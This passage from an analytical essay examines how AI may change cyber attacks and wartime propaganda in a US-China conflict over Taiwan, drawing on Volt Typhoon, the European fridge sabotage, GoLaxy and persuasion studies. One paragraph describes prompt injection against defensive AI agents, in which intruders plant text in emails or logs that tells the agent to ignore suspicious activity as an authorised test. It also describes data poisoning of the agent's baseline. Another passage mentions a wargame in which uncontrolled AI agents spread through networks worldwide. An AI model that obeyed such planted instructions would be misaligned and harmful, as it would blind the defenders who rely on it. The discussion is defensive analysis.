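Sulmeyer identifies three limits that have kept publicly known cyber operations tactical. Attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, complicated secrecy rules hindered them, and they had too few experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to affect all three limits, but mainly the shortage of experts.

An invented example shows why that shortage matters. Suppose a state's hackers enter 5 useful enemy networks a month, and defenders find and remove 5% of the hidden intrusions each month. The number of usable intrusions will settle at about 100, where defenders remove as many each month as the hackers add. If AI lets the same staff enter 20 networks a month, the number will settle at about 400. But if AI also helps defenders find and remove 20% of the intrusions each month, the number will fall back to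 about 100.

More intrusions would also make the result of a coordinated attack more predictable. Suppose a plan works only if a port, a railway and a fuel depot all stop operating on the same morning, and each attack has a 60% chance of success. With one attack on each target, the plan has about a 22% chance of working. If the attacker prepares three independent attacks per target, the chance of stopping each one rises to 94%, and the plan's chance of working rises to 82%.

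That gain disappears if the attacks share a weakness. For example, if dockworkers can run the port with paper and radios, all three attacks on its software fail. The attacker also has to predict how long the disruption will last, which depends on the supply of spare parts and how well tired people improvise. AI could rehearse an attack on a copy of the port's network, but the rehearsal would not show how the dockworkers would respond.

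An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, argues that automation makes cyber attacks more efficient but not much more effective, and that the gains shrink as the stakes rise. According to the article, language models reproduce familiar patterns, while the most important operations depend on creativity and deception. Claude Mythos Preview has weakened part of this argument by finding flaws that people had missed for decades. But the argument is still strong for operations that depend on a particular military effect, such as a power cut meant to delay an enemy fleet, because nobody can test that effect in advance.

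A defender who learns about an intrusion can remove it, so agencies tell few people about their access. Generals cannot plan a landing around access they do not know about, and even if they do know, they cannot be sure that it will work on the day.

AI does not change these rules, but it could weaken one reason for them. An agency with 400 usable intrusions loses less when one becomes known than an agency with a handful, so it might share more of them with military planners. Governments would decide whether to allow this, and intelligence agencies have other reasons to protect their methods.

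### From peacetime access to a late convoy

If China wanted to use cyber attacks to slow American forces in a war over Taiwan, it would have to start preparing years earlier. In February 2024, American security agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States and its territories, including Guam. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Because the choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis. China denies responsibility.

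The Volt Typhoon hackers mostly used stolen accounts and administrative tools already on their victims' computers, so their activity resembled normal work. Artex, by contrast, is fast but conspicuous, and the public record does not show that AI agents can stay hidden for five years. The Volt Typhoon case is also evidence only that the hackers gained access, not that they caused damage.

Military transport is especially exposed to cyber attack because the US armed forces rely on private shipping companies, airlines and railways. A US Senate committee reported in 2014 that hackers had broken into such contractors or otherwise disrupted them about 50 times in one year. It attributed at least 20 successful intrusions to China. US Transportation Command had known about only two of them.

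If hackers disabled a port's scheduling software at the start of a war, ships could still load, but more slowly. The effect of the delay would depend on how long Taiwan could fight without resupply. If Taiwan had enough air-defence missiles for 30 days and the first American supply ships were due on day 25, a three-day delay would be harmless. But a ten-day delay would leave Taiwan without missiles for five days, which could be enough for it to lose control of its airspace and perhaps the war. If it had stored enough missiles for 60 days, the same attack would achieve very little.

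Repairs also limit the effect of a cyber attack. Suppose an attack halves a port's capacity for six days, which delays three days' worth of cargo. If crews then work nights and run the port at 120% of its normal rate, they will clear the backlog in 15 days. To keep the port slow, the attacker would need to break in again while defenders were searching for it. Cyber attacks are therefore likely to have the most effect in the first days of a war and to matter less in one that lasts for years.

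China would also have reasons to hold back. An invading army would need Taiwan's ports and electricity, just as Russia may have wanted Ukraine's grid. Cutting power to American cities could make Americans more willing to fight and would use up access that China might want later.

Cyber attacks could therefore decide a short, close campaign, and so meet the campaign test, if they delayed something that one side urgently needed. It is much harder to see how they could force a major power to give up its aims without an invasion, a blockade or other use of force. The clearest example so far of a cyber operation with strategic effects in an armed conflict involved supermarket freezers, though the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* predicted that states would increasingly use cyber operations for such effects.

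### Seven hundred sites in one night

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers raised the temperature in fridges and freezers at about 700 sites in France, most of them supermarkets. At least 15 fires broke out, according to *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026). One supermarket owner estimated the total cost at tens of millions of euros (*French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation*, AsiaOne, 2026).

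A second wave of cyberattacks in early November hit more than 100 businesses and other sites in at least 11 European countries. It also affected refrigerators at three sites of France's national blood service, where staff had to move some of the blood. Hackers had probed refrigeration systems for weeks before the attacks, according to Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026).

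Companies had connected the refrigeration controllers to the internet so that technicians could adjust them remotely, and many still had their default passwords. *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026), by the security firm DomainTools, calls the hackers' method "trivial" and explains that they could do the damage with ordinary commands. At one supermarket near Bordeaux, they reportedly extended a defrost cycle to eight hours, which heated the equipment to about 50°C.

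It is unclear whether AI played any part in the attacks. Belgium's cyber agency said after the second wave that it did not know (Martin 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). The attacks show that hackers can cause physical damage at hundreds of sites in one night, probably without advanced AI. AI might make attacks on this scale possible against better-protected equipment, but these attacks are not evidence that it already has.

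The culprits are also in dispute. On 9 November, France blamed the October wave on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. French investigators cited traces of Farsi, the infrastructure behind the sabotage and similarities to the unit's earlier operations. Iran routinely denies such accusations. Two pro-Russian groups had already claimed responsibility for the supermarket attacks, but DomainTools found no independent evidence for their claim or for France's. The French report did not address the November wave, and Romania's cybersecurity chief said he did not suspect a state.

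Whoever was responsible, the attacks were much better at causing damage than at producing a planned military effect. Fires broke out at about one in 47 of the French sites, and the hackers could hardly have predicted which ones. The same night, they also attacked control equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, but French officials described the disruption as moderate. France summoned Iran's ambassador and promised to seek European sanctions in response, so if Iran did order the attack to intimidate France, it does not seem to have worked.

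Something similar may have happened to the United States in August, when refrigerators failed at six or more shops on its military bases. The Pentagon is treating the failures as a suspected cyber attack, with Iran as a suspect, according to an unnamed source cited by AsiaOne. Spoiled groceries would inconvenience a base at war but would not ground its aircraft.

### Will safer code favour defenders?

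Burdette and colleagues at RAND expect AI to eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers, because it will reduce the number of flaws in new code. This prediction is reasonable, and both Project Glasswing and recent progress in computer-checked proofs support it.

Fewer flaws per line of code might still leave as many flaws overall. If AI removes 80% of the flaws in each thousand lines of code but developers write five times as much, the total stays the same. Attackers can also break into a well-written system if its owner never changed the default password.

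Old equipment will delay the benefit of more secure controllers. Suppose operators replace a twentieth of their industrial controllers each year. Five years after perfectly secure ones go on sale, three quarters of the controllers in use will still be the old kind. Attackers can concentrate on the old ones, and a war in the early 2030s would come before most operators had replaced them.

The companies that make old equipment may have little reason to fix it. Many of the hacked refrigeration controllers came from the Danish company Danfoss, which had stopped updating them. In an October 2025 newsletter, Danfoss said that continued support would bring new obligations under European cybersecurity law to maintain security updates. From December 2027, the European Union will require makers to support products for their expected lifetime. The law should make future equipment safer, but it has given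 at least one manufacturer a reason to stop supporting older equipment. A Belgian installer said that the hacked units needed physical changes as well as new software, so technicians would have to work on them one at a time.

The transition could also tempt a country to strike early. If China expected to lose much of its access to American networks by 2032, that access would be more useful in a war in 2029 than in one in 2032. The expected loss would be a poor reason to start a war, but a leader who already favoured an invasion might see it as a reason not to wait.

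As defenders rely more on AI, they give attackers a new target. A defensive agent reads emails, files and activity logs, and an intruder can hide instructions in them, for example to ignore suspicious activity because it is an authorised test. This is known as prompt injection. An intruder could also corrupt the data from which a model learns what normal activity looks like. The danger grows with the agent's authority, because an intruder who takes control of an agent that saves defenders time by changing settings on 10,000 computers can change those settings too.

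### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 other claims about its character. Lohn considers how each might change as AI advances, from today's systems to ones that overcome what now seem to be hard limits. Lohn describes these judgements as preliminary and concludes that the subject has too many aspects for a single answer about whether attack or defence has the advantage.

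The table applies five features from Lohn's list to a war over Taiwan.

| Feature of cyber conflict | What AI could change | What would probably stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders shape the networks they defend | They could rearrange networks and plant false systems faster | They could not replace a port's cranes during the war |
| Attackers choose when to strike | They could prepare many intrusions for the same hour | They would risk losing access while they waited |
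| Defenders need reliable systems | They could test repairs more thoroughly before installing them | They could not easily shut down a busy port to install them |
| Attack methods stop working and their effects are hard to predict | Attackers could replace a lost method sooner | The effects would still depend on how people reacted |
| Cyber conflict is slower at higher levels of war | Staffs could plan and prepare large operations faster | Ships would still need days to cross the Pacific |

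AI changes the computer work in each row much more than the physical or political part, so its progress in hacking tests is a poor measure of its likely effect on a war. Cost is no better a guide, because estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs vary by a factor of a million, as Lohn notes.

### Behind an air gap

Weisiger expects air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, to limit even AGI. They are especially difficult for AI agents, which rely on seeing the result of each attempt before they try again. Code that crosses the gap on a memory stick cannot send results back, so whoever writes it has to anticipate every problem or make the code intelligent enough to solve problems alone.

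Attackers have crossed air gaps before. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, probably after someone carried it inside on a removable drive. Its creators needed detailed knowledge of the plant and its equipment. AI could help attackers write such code faster, and they might include a small language model with it. But the model would need a computer powerful enough to run it, and somebody might notice the extra load on that computer.

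Air gaps make work harder for defenders too. Lohn lists the inconvenience of working in air-gapped facilities as one consequence of weak cyber defence. Staff have to carry in every software update, so fixes arrive late. The network also cannot use an AI model in a distant data centre to look for intruders, so it would need its own model and computers on site.

An air gap is practical for a missile battery or a weapons laboratory, but much less so for a port, which has to exchange information with shipping companies, railways and customs officers all day. Air gaps therefore protect weapons better than they protect the supplies those weapons need, which is another reason to expect cyber attacks on logistics.

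Small organisations can improvise after a cyber attack. Chan, Burrows and Hadjicostis (2026) reported in *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* that hackers turned the refrigeration at an Athens butcher's shop up to 150°C, and a technician took two hours to regain control. The meat survived, and the staff then switched off the units' Wi-Fi connection. A chain with hundreds of shops that did the same would lose the remote alerts that warn it when a freezer fails.

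The French blood service kept its stocks because it had an independent system for monitoring temperatures. A port could likewise keep a separate record of its cargo, which would let it continue working after an attack without disconnecting everything.

### Acting before the culprit is known

A cyber attack could also influence a war if leaders react without knowing who is responsible. France took about four weeks to publicly blame Iran for the October attacks, although Microsoft had privately reached the same conclusion at least two weeks earlier. Euronews' *Hot freezers, lost GPS and fake bombs* (2026) reports that investigators have found a culprit for only three of the incidents counted by Europe's main technology industry group. A four-week delay would take up almost all of the 30 days that Taiwan could hold out in the supply example. The uncertainty would matter most in the crisis before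 the fighting, because China would be the obvious suspect once Chinese and American forces were shooting at each other.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a simulated crisis in which members of two US House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, Chinese forces effectively quarantined Taiwan during an exercise while American intelligence detected preparations for cyber attacks. The players had to respond to a threat that had not yet caused any damage. The agent may be a poor guide to what China would do in a war, because the cyber operations it was trained on took place in peacetime.

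American officials would face a similar problem if they received intelligence that China had far better hacking agents than they did. They could not test the Chinese system, and a public warning might reveal how they had found out about it. Steps such as repairing exposed equipment and preparing to run ports by hand would make sense even if the intelligence was wrong. Attacking first would not, since the suspected lead might be smaller than it seemed. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends more wargames on AI-enabled attacks, stronger infrastructure and wider access to AI experts in government.

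A RAND crisis game illustrates the danger of assigning blame too quickly. Players advised the US president after a major cyber attack. About a week later in the game, they learned that investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through computer networks worldwide and had no known motive. If the president had already retaliated against China, the United States would have struck a country that had nothing to do with the attack.

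## AI propaganda in wartime

A state can also target its enemy's people with influence operations, which are organised, often disguised efforts by a state or its helpers to change what an audience believes or does. AI has made these operations cheaper, and it has been used for them on a large scale in the fighting with Iran. It is much less clear that AI propaganda can weaken a country at war, because most of the evidence covers only how much material AI produces and how many people see it.

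### Six steps from data to message

Suppose China wanted the Philippines to keep American forces out of its bases during a war over Taiwan. Its operators would first collect data, such as public posts that show what Filipinos fear and whom they trust. They would then choose audiences, perhaps families living near the bases. Next they would build false identities, such as a retired nurse in a nearby town, and produce posts, videos and articles for those identities to share. They would distribute the material through social media or real news outlets. Finally, they would measure which messages spread and adjust the next ones.

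AI can help with every step of a propaganda campaign, but it probably helps most with content and false identities. One person might keep ten false identities consistent, each with its own history and slang, while software could run thousands and answer anyone who replied. Distribution is harder to automate because platforms and editors control much of what people see, and audiences tend to ignore strangers. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI gave operators more volume and better translations but did not help them put the content in front of people in a credible way, according to the Los Angeles news site LAist.

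### What the GoLaxy papers claim

One of the most detailed public descriptions of an automated propaganda operation comes from 399 pages of what appear to be internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with nearly 1,000 employees. Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist who advises Vanderbilt University, received a link to the documents in April 2025. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts how he and the political scientist Brett Benson worked out what they contained. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, according to Defense One (2025), but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls the company.

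GoLaxy calls its product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. As Benson and Goldstein read the documents, the software gathers millions of data points from social media, builds psychological profiles and uses DeepSeek's language model to create lifelike false identities. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the system analyzes how its targets think and speak, including their dialect, and creates a fictional character with similar traits who can join their discussions. The documents also list files on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

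The evidence for these abilities is uneven. The names and photographs of Americans suggest that GoLaxy really did collect data on them. Its past operations are harder to judge. The AI Incident Database (2025), a public register of harm involving AI, lists three that press reports attribute to the company:

- When Hong Kong's National Security Law met resistance in 2020, GoLaxy reportedly monitored 180,000 of the city's Twitter accounts to help fight it.
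- In 2022 and 2023, it allegedly used fake Facebook accounts to amplify praise for China's Zero Covid policy.
- Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, it reportedly recommended messages that would weaken the governing Democratic Progressive Party.

The Hong Kong work was surveillance, and recommending a message to a client does not show that voters believed it. Taiwan's governing party kept the presidency in 2024 but lost its majority in parliament, and neither result shows whether GoLaxy changed any votes.

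In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), Goldstein and Benson went further, writing that GoLaxy had already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan and that AI-driven propaganda was "operational". GoLaxy denied that it had built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals. Both the documents and the denial need caution, because a company that sells to the state has reason to exaggerate its abilities to customers and to deny them to journalists. After the New York Times asked for comment, pages began to disappear from GoLaxy's website, including a section on its government relationships. This suggests that GoLaxy wanted to hide those relationships, but it is not evidence that its invented characters persuade anyone.

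GoLaxy also has many competitors. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a large commercial market in China for monitoring and steering public opinion. Most of the work is domestic, but some firms are extending it to Western social media. In a war, Beijing could presumably turn this industry against an enemy's public much faster than it could build a new one.

### Fakes and cartoons from the war against Iran

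In the first two weeks of the war against Iran in 2026, the New York Times identified more than 110 different AI-made images and videos. They showed explosions in Tel Aviv that never happened, Iranians mourning their dead and American warships under attack (New York Times, quoted in Currier 2026). People saw the fakes millions of times on public platforms and also shared them in private messages that nobody could count.

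Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* claims that a coordinated pro-Iranian campaign drew more than 145 million views in under two weeks, over 105 million of them on TikTok. Cyabra, which sells software for detecting such campaigns, classed 19% of the accounts it analysed as inauthentic. Dozens of accounts posted videos with identical dialogue, and one account posted seven similar videos within a minute. Some captions seemed to include the instructions typed into the AI tool.

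The campaign first exaggerated Iran's strength. When the US military released footage of strikes on Iranian warplanes, fake accounts claimed within hours that the planes were painted decoys. A later wave of videos showed American military funerals, weeping soldiers and bereaved children. Cyabra traced more than 40 million views of this material to 47 accounts.

The coordination is fairly convincing evidence of a campaign, though Cyabra profits from alarm about such campaigns, and similar videos alone cannot prove that Tehran ordered them. Some people also make fakes for money. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* points out that X pays users according to how many people see their posts, so a faked missile strike can earn its creator money whichever side it favours.

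Much of the wartime material did not try to deceive anyone. Iran's supporters posted LEGO-style animations that ridiculed Donald Trump, while the White House mixed footage of bombing with clips from *Top Gun* and references to video games. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls the LEGO videos the real innovation of the war. They told a story over several minutes, and people kept watching.

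A fake of a burning aircraft carrier loses much of its force once viewers learn that the ship is undamaged. Fact-checkers can do little about a LEGO cartoon, because nobody thinks it is real, and its makers need only entertain people long enough for them to absorb its view of the war. Realistic fakes can work in a similar way, however. Alexios Mantzarlis, who helped found an Italian fact-checking organisation, argues that people scrolling quickly retain an impression even of fakes they would have recognised had they paused.

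### How much of the falsehood comes from AI?

A study of the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 suggests that AI accounts for only part of the false content spread in wartime. The Israeli Internet Association analysed 592 fact-checks by 50 organisations in 23 countries. About a fifth of the false items came from AI tools, The Jerusalem Post reported, while more than 70% used real material out of context. For example, someone passed off a 2015 video of a firefighting drill in China as an Iranian attack on oil refineries in Haifa. Overall, 72% of the false items mainly served Iran, as did 90% of those made with AI.

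This conflicts with The Cipher Brief's opinion article *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, which states that AI produced more of that war's misinformation than older methods did. The 592 fact-checks are better evidence because they provide a count, although fact-checkers choose what to examine and may miss falsehoods that circulate in private.

The New York Times counted only AI fakes and Cyabra counted views, so their numbers from 2026 are not comparable. The best indication of a trend is the share of volunteer-written notes on disputed X posts that mention AI. According to Brookings, this was about 7% to 8% in early 2026, up from 1.5% around the 2024 American election. Some volunteers may have mistaken genuine footage for AI fakes.

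A false claim can be useful in a short war even if it doesn't last long. In June 2025, Iranian state television showed an apparently AI-made photograph of a crashed Israeli F-35 fighter, and officials repeated the claim that Iran had shot down several. State television withdrew the claim on 10 July, more than two weeks after the fighting had ended, according to Factnameh's *The First AI War*, an analysis by Iranian fact-checkers based in Canada.

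### A false think tank and seven false journalists

OpenAI grades the influence campaigns it finds on a scale from 1 to 6, and few get more than 2. On 8 October 2026, it disclosed a Russian campaign graded 5 and an Iranian one graded 4 (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*). OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both.

The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America under a false identity, Mia Clark. The local staff they hired wrote most of the centre's material and apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT for forged leaks and the scripts of fake recordings. In one recording, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which appeared during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed employee of the state water company said that the government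 was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to issue a denial.

Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and offered real editors articles about the conflict with the United States. About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of the articles. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

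Both campaigns fit Nimmo's point about distribution. They did best where they borrowed the credibility of an institution or an editor, and OpenAI said they closely resembled complex operations from before AI. But OpenAI's scale measures how far a message travels, not whether it persuades people. An official denial shows that a government worried about a rumour, but the rumour may have persuaded few people. OpenAI can also see only what people do with its own models, so it would probably have missed a campaign that relied on DeepSeek.

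### What changes minds

Experiments can measure persuasion directly by comparing people who receive a message with similar people who do not. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against several kinds of skilled persuader in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

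| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had researched the issues for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have said in their place.

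The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A wartime propagandist could use such an AI to produce persuasive false claims faster than anyone could check them.

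The AI also persuaded people to act, though the action was easy. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

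These participants had agreed to a long conversation, which few people would have with a propagandist. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more realistic situation. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began quietly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit naturally into a conversation. Other participants used a normal chatbot for the whole period, and some of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

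Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point shift was too small to distinguish from chance, although there was a small effect on a more sensitive scale that combined three questions.

This gap exists partly because 40% of the users in the covert group never came across the policy, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics. On the three-question scale, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign. Velez and colleagues estimate that counting only the people the covert arguments reached would double the campaign's effect, to about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A passing remark in a conversation about job applications is also a much weaker argument than a sustained discussion.

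A more forceful chatbot might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to detect. Users in the covert group already rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did and were less willing to keep using it.

### From views to loyalty

The 145 million views that Cyabra reported cannot be converted into a number of changed minds. Some viewers already supported Iran, some knew that the videos were fake, and some saw only a second or two as they scrolled past. As an illustration with invented figures, if each viewer saw ten of the videos, there were 14.5 million viewers. If a tenth of them believed what they saw, and a tenth of those believers changed their opinion of the war, the campaign changed 145,000 minds across many countries. The true number could be far higher or close to zero.

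People may also change their opinion without changing what they do. Someone who decides that a war is going badly may still pay taxes, work at a shipyard or report for duty.

Wartime loyalty is much harder to change than the opinions tested in the experiments. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on divisive issues. Somebody whose city is under missile attack has probably thought hard about the enemy and has friends and relatives who would object to a change of side. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little, whereas a soldier who deserts may face prison or death. Governments at war also censor hostile messages, and people tend to distrust messages they know came from the enemy. According to The Cipher Brief, Iran largely failed to win over Iraq's Shia population during the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, despite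 sharing their branch of Islam.

War could make some people easier to influence, however. Those who are frightened or cut off from news may believe a rumour they would have checked in peacetime, especially if it concerns their own safety. A message can also help the enemy without asking anyone to change sides. It is probably easier to convince a family that the road out of a city is about to close than that their country deserves to lose, and families rushing to leave could crowd the road and delay an army. Neither experiment tested people in such conditions, so the size of these effects is unknown.

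### Wearing down support at home

A government that loses public support may limit a war or end it early. Brookings argues that Iran, which could not match American and Israeli firepower, used false images of damage partly to outlast the Trump administration's willingness to fight. That would be a sensible strategy for the weaker side, and the fake funerals that Cyabra found fit it well.

Nobody has isolated the effect of AI fakes on American opinion of the war. Real casualties, fuel prices and the President's earlier promises to stay out of long wars also gave Americans reasons to oppose it, so it would be difficult to say how much of any fall in support came from AI.

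This route is also slow. A three-week war over one island might end before public opinion mattered much. In a war of several years, public opinion could matter a great deal, but the propagandist would have to keep persuading the same people. If 1% of American adults, about 2.7 million people, each had a 14-minute conversation like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, average agreement across the whole country would shift by about 0.13 points on the 100-point scale. Months later, only about 0.02 points of that shift would remain.

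A small shift in opinion could still be decisive where the public is almost evenly split. Velez and colleagues say that even the covert effect they found could matter in a close election, which can bring in a government that wants to stop fighting. The attacker would need luck, however, because it usually cannot know in advance that a vote will be so close.

### Putting pressure on allies

In a war over Taiwan, the United States would need other governments to let it use bases, ports and airspace. An influence campaign against an ally could therefore have a military effect even if it changed no minds in the United States. Marc Owen Jones, a professor at Northwestern University in Qatar, sees this aim in the Iranian fakes. He suggests in Ward's *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war* that exaggerated Iranian successes added to the pressure on Gulf states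 to push for de-escalation.

The evidence that the propaganda worked is weak. Several Gulf states struck back at Iran, so the fakes did not keep them out of the war. Iran was also firing real missiles at the region, which gave governments plenty of reason to ask for a ceasefire regardless of the fakes.

Influencing an allied government may still be an attacker's most promising route, because a few people can make the decision within days. The GoLaxy files suggest how a campaign might approach them. If a cabinet minister is unsure about American bases, operators could find out which newspapers the minister reads, which experts the minister trusts and which voters the minister worries about. They could then place an article by an invented journalist in one of those papers and have fake constituents write to the minister about it. The campaign would not need millions of views, and it might never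 be included in any count of influence operations.

If the ally's security service exposed the campaign, the minister might become less willing to do what China wanted. Allied governments could also check a false claim about an American defeat through their intelligence services, embassies and direct lines to Washington.

### Orders that soldiers cannot trust

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, a video appeared on the hacked website of a Ukrainian television channel. It seemed to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. The head did not quite match the body, and the voice sounded wrong. Zelensky soon rejected the message in a real video, and no Ukrainian unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake.

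The fake failed for several reasons besides its poor quality. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video. Zelensky appeared on screen almost every day, so people could compare the fake with him. Soldiers also take orders from officers they know, and few would surrender because of an online video.

A modern fake would look and sound much better, but most of these obstacles would remain. An attacker would have a better chance if it cut off a company's communications for a day and then sent it a false order in the brigade commander's voice, perhaps for something ordinary such as moving to the next village. AI could imitate the voice and answer simple questions. Armed forces protect their orders with codes and encrypted radios, so the attacker would also need to defeat those protections or reach soldiers using ordinary phones.

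Senior leaders can be fooled too, at least briefly. Trump said that videos of the aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on fire led him to call his generals, who told him that nobody had even shot at the ship. The check worked because the President could reach people who knew the answer. In a nuclear crisis, or if communications with the fleet were down, a leader might have to wait much longer for an answer.

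A forged order can do damage even if everyone recognises it as fake. Suppose a brigade headquarters receives 40 orders a day. After one convincing forgery, its officers start confirming every order over a second channel, which takes six minutes per order. The checks then take four hours of staff time a day, even if the enemy never sends another fake. A unit that needed to leave a position within five minutes would have to choose between obeying an unconfirmed order and staying under fire. A quick way to authenticate orders would therefore save time as well as prevent deception.

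### Making true footage look fake

As people learn how good AI fakes have become, they can more easily dismiss real evidence. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend" in 2018, because it benefits anyone who wants to deny a true accusation.

After the strike on the school in Minab, opposition media and Iranians abroad dismissed genuine images of the victims as AI-made or recycled. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, an organisation that examines such footage, told the Reuters Institute that these critics had relied on impressions, such as that the lighting looked too good. The claims spread widely before investigators confirmed that the images were real. AI-made pictures of the victims were also circulating, which made the accusation easier to believe.

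Some people invent technical evidence that real pictures are fake. The Cipher Brief describes false heat maps that labelled press photographs of a strike in eastern Tehran as AI-made. In another case, a fake research institute claimed to have found signs of forgery in a New York Times photograph. The test was meaningless because it used a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original file, but the claim drew more than 600,000 views.

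People may even doubt whether a leader is alive. In March 2026, after rumours that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died, some viewers thought they saw six fingers on his hand in a genuine video. X's chatbot, Grok, wrongly flagged videos of him as fakes. Netanyahu released more videos to prove that he was alive, but the speculation continued.

The main military harm from such doubt is delay. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that fakes had slowed his team's investigations without fundamentally changing how it examines possible war crimes. In the Minab case, the United Nations mission still established what had happened, but only months later. An ally deciding this week whether to keep supplying weapons cannot wait months for a finding. The delay helps the side with more to hide, which will not always be the side that spreads the most fakes.

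Cameras could reduce the problem by attaching a digital signature to each image, so anyone could check where it came from and whether someone had altered it. Alimardani says most phones do not yet do this and most platforms do not show such information to users. Signatures would also do little for people without an internet connection, and by early March, internet traffic in Iran had fallen to about 1% of its normal level.

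### Zweibelson's phantasmal war

Some writers expect AGI to turn such confusion into a weapon that could bring down a society. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) imagines a "phantasmal war" in which AGI destroys social cohesion and people's shared sense of what is real, and argues that this could do far more damage than bombs and bullets.

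Zweibelson opens with a fictional war in 2030 that does not really illustrate the idea. An American AGI takes control of the country's defences, a Chinese AGI responds, and within hours almost all advanced technology in the world stops working. People in the story can still agree on what is true, so it would fit better in a discussion of cyber attacks.

A stronger case for the hypothesis starts from the persuasion experiments. An AGI could hold long conversations with every citizen at once, remember each conversation, and invent documents, witnesses and experts to support its claims. If it also controlled the chatbots and news feeds that people use to check facts, they might have no independent source. Velez and colleagues' study cannot rule this out because its covert chatbot was so restrained.

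In the same experiments, however, most effects of a single conversation faded within months, so the AGI would need people to keep talking to it and to keep trusting it as its behaviour changed. The defending country would presumably have powerful AI of its own, which could look for coordinated lies and warn people about them. Citizens would also still see for themselves whether the lights were on, the shops had food and their neighbours' children had come home from the front. The hypothesis rests only on argument so far. The evidence from Iran falls well short of it, since Iranians and Israelis saw many fakes but both states kept fighting and governing.

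For a few hours after a surprise attack, failing networks and widespread false videos might leave people unsure whether their government still existed. Officials might hesitate over whose instructions to follow, which could matter if enemy troops were landing at the same time. A government could prepare by setting up radio stations that work without the internet and making sure everyone knows the chain of authority in advance.

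Permanently destroying a society's ability to agree on basic facts could work against the attacker's aims. A state that wants territory or concessions needs an enemy government that can recognise its losses, agree to terms and make its people accept them. If half the population believed the war was already won and the other half believed the president was an AI-generated fake, nobody could sign a peace that the country would keep.

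## AGI, surprise weapons and nuclear deterrence

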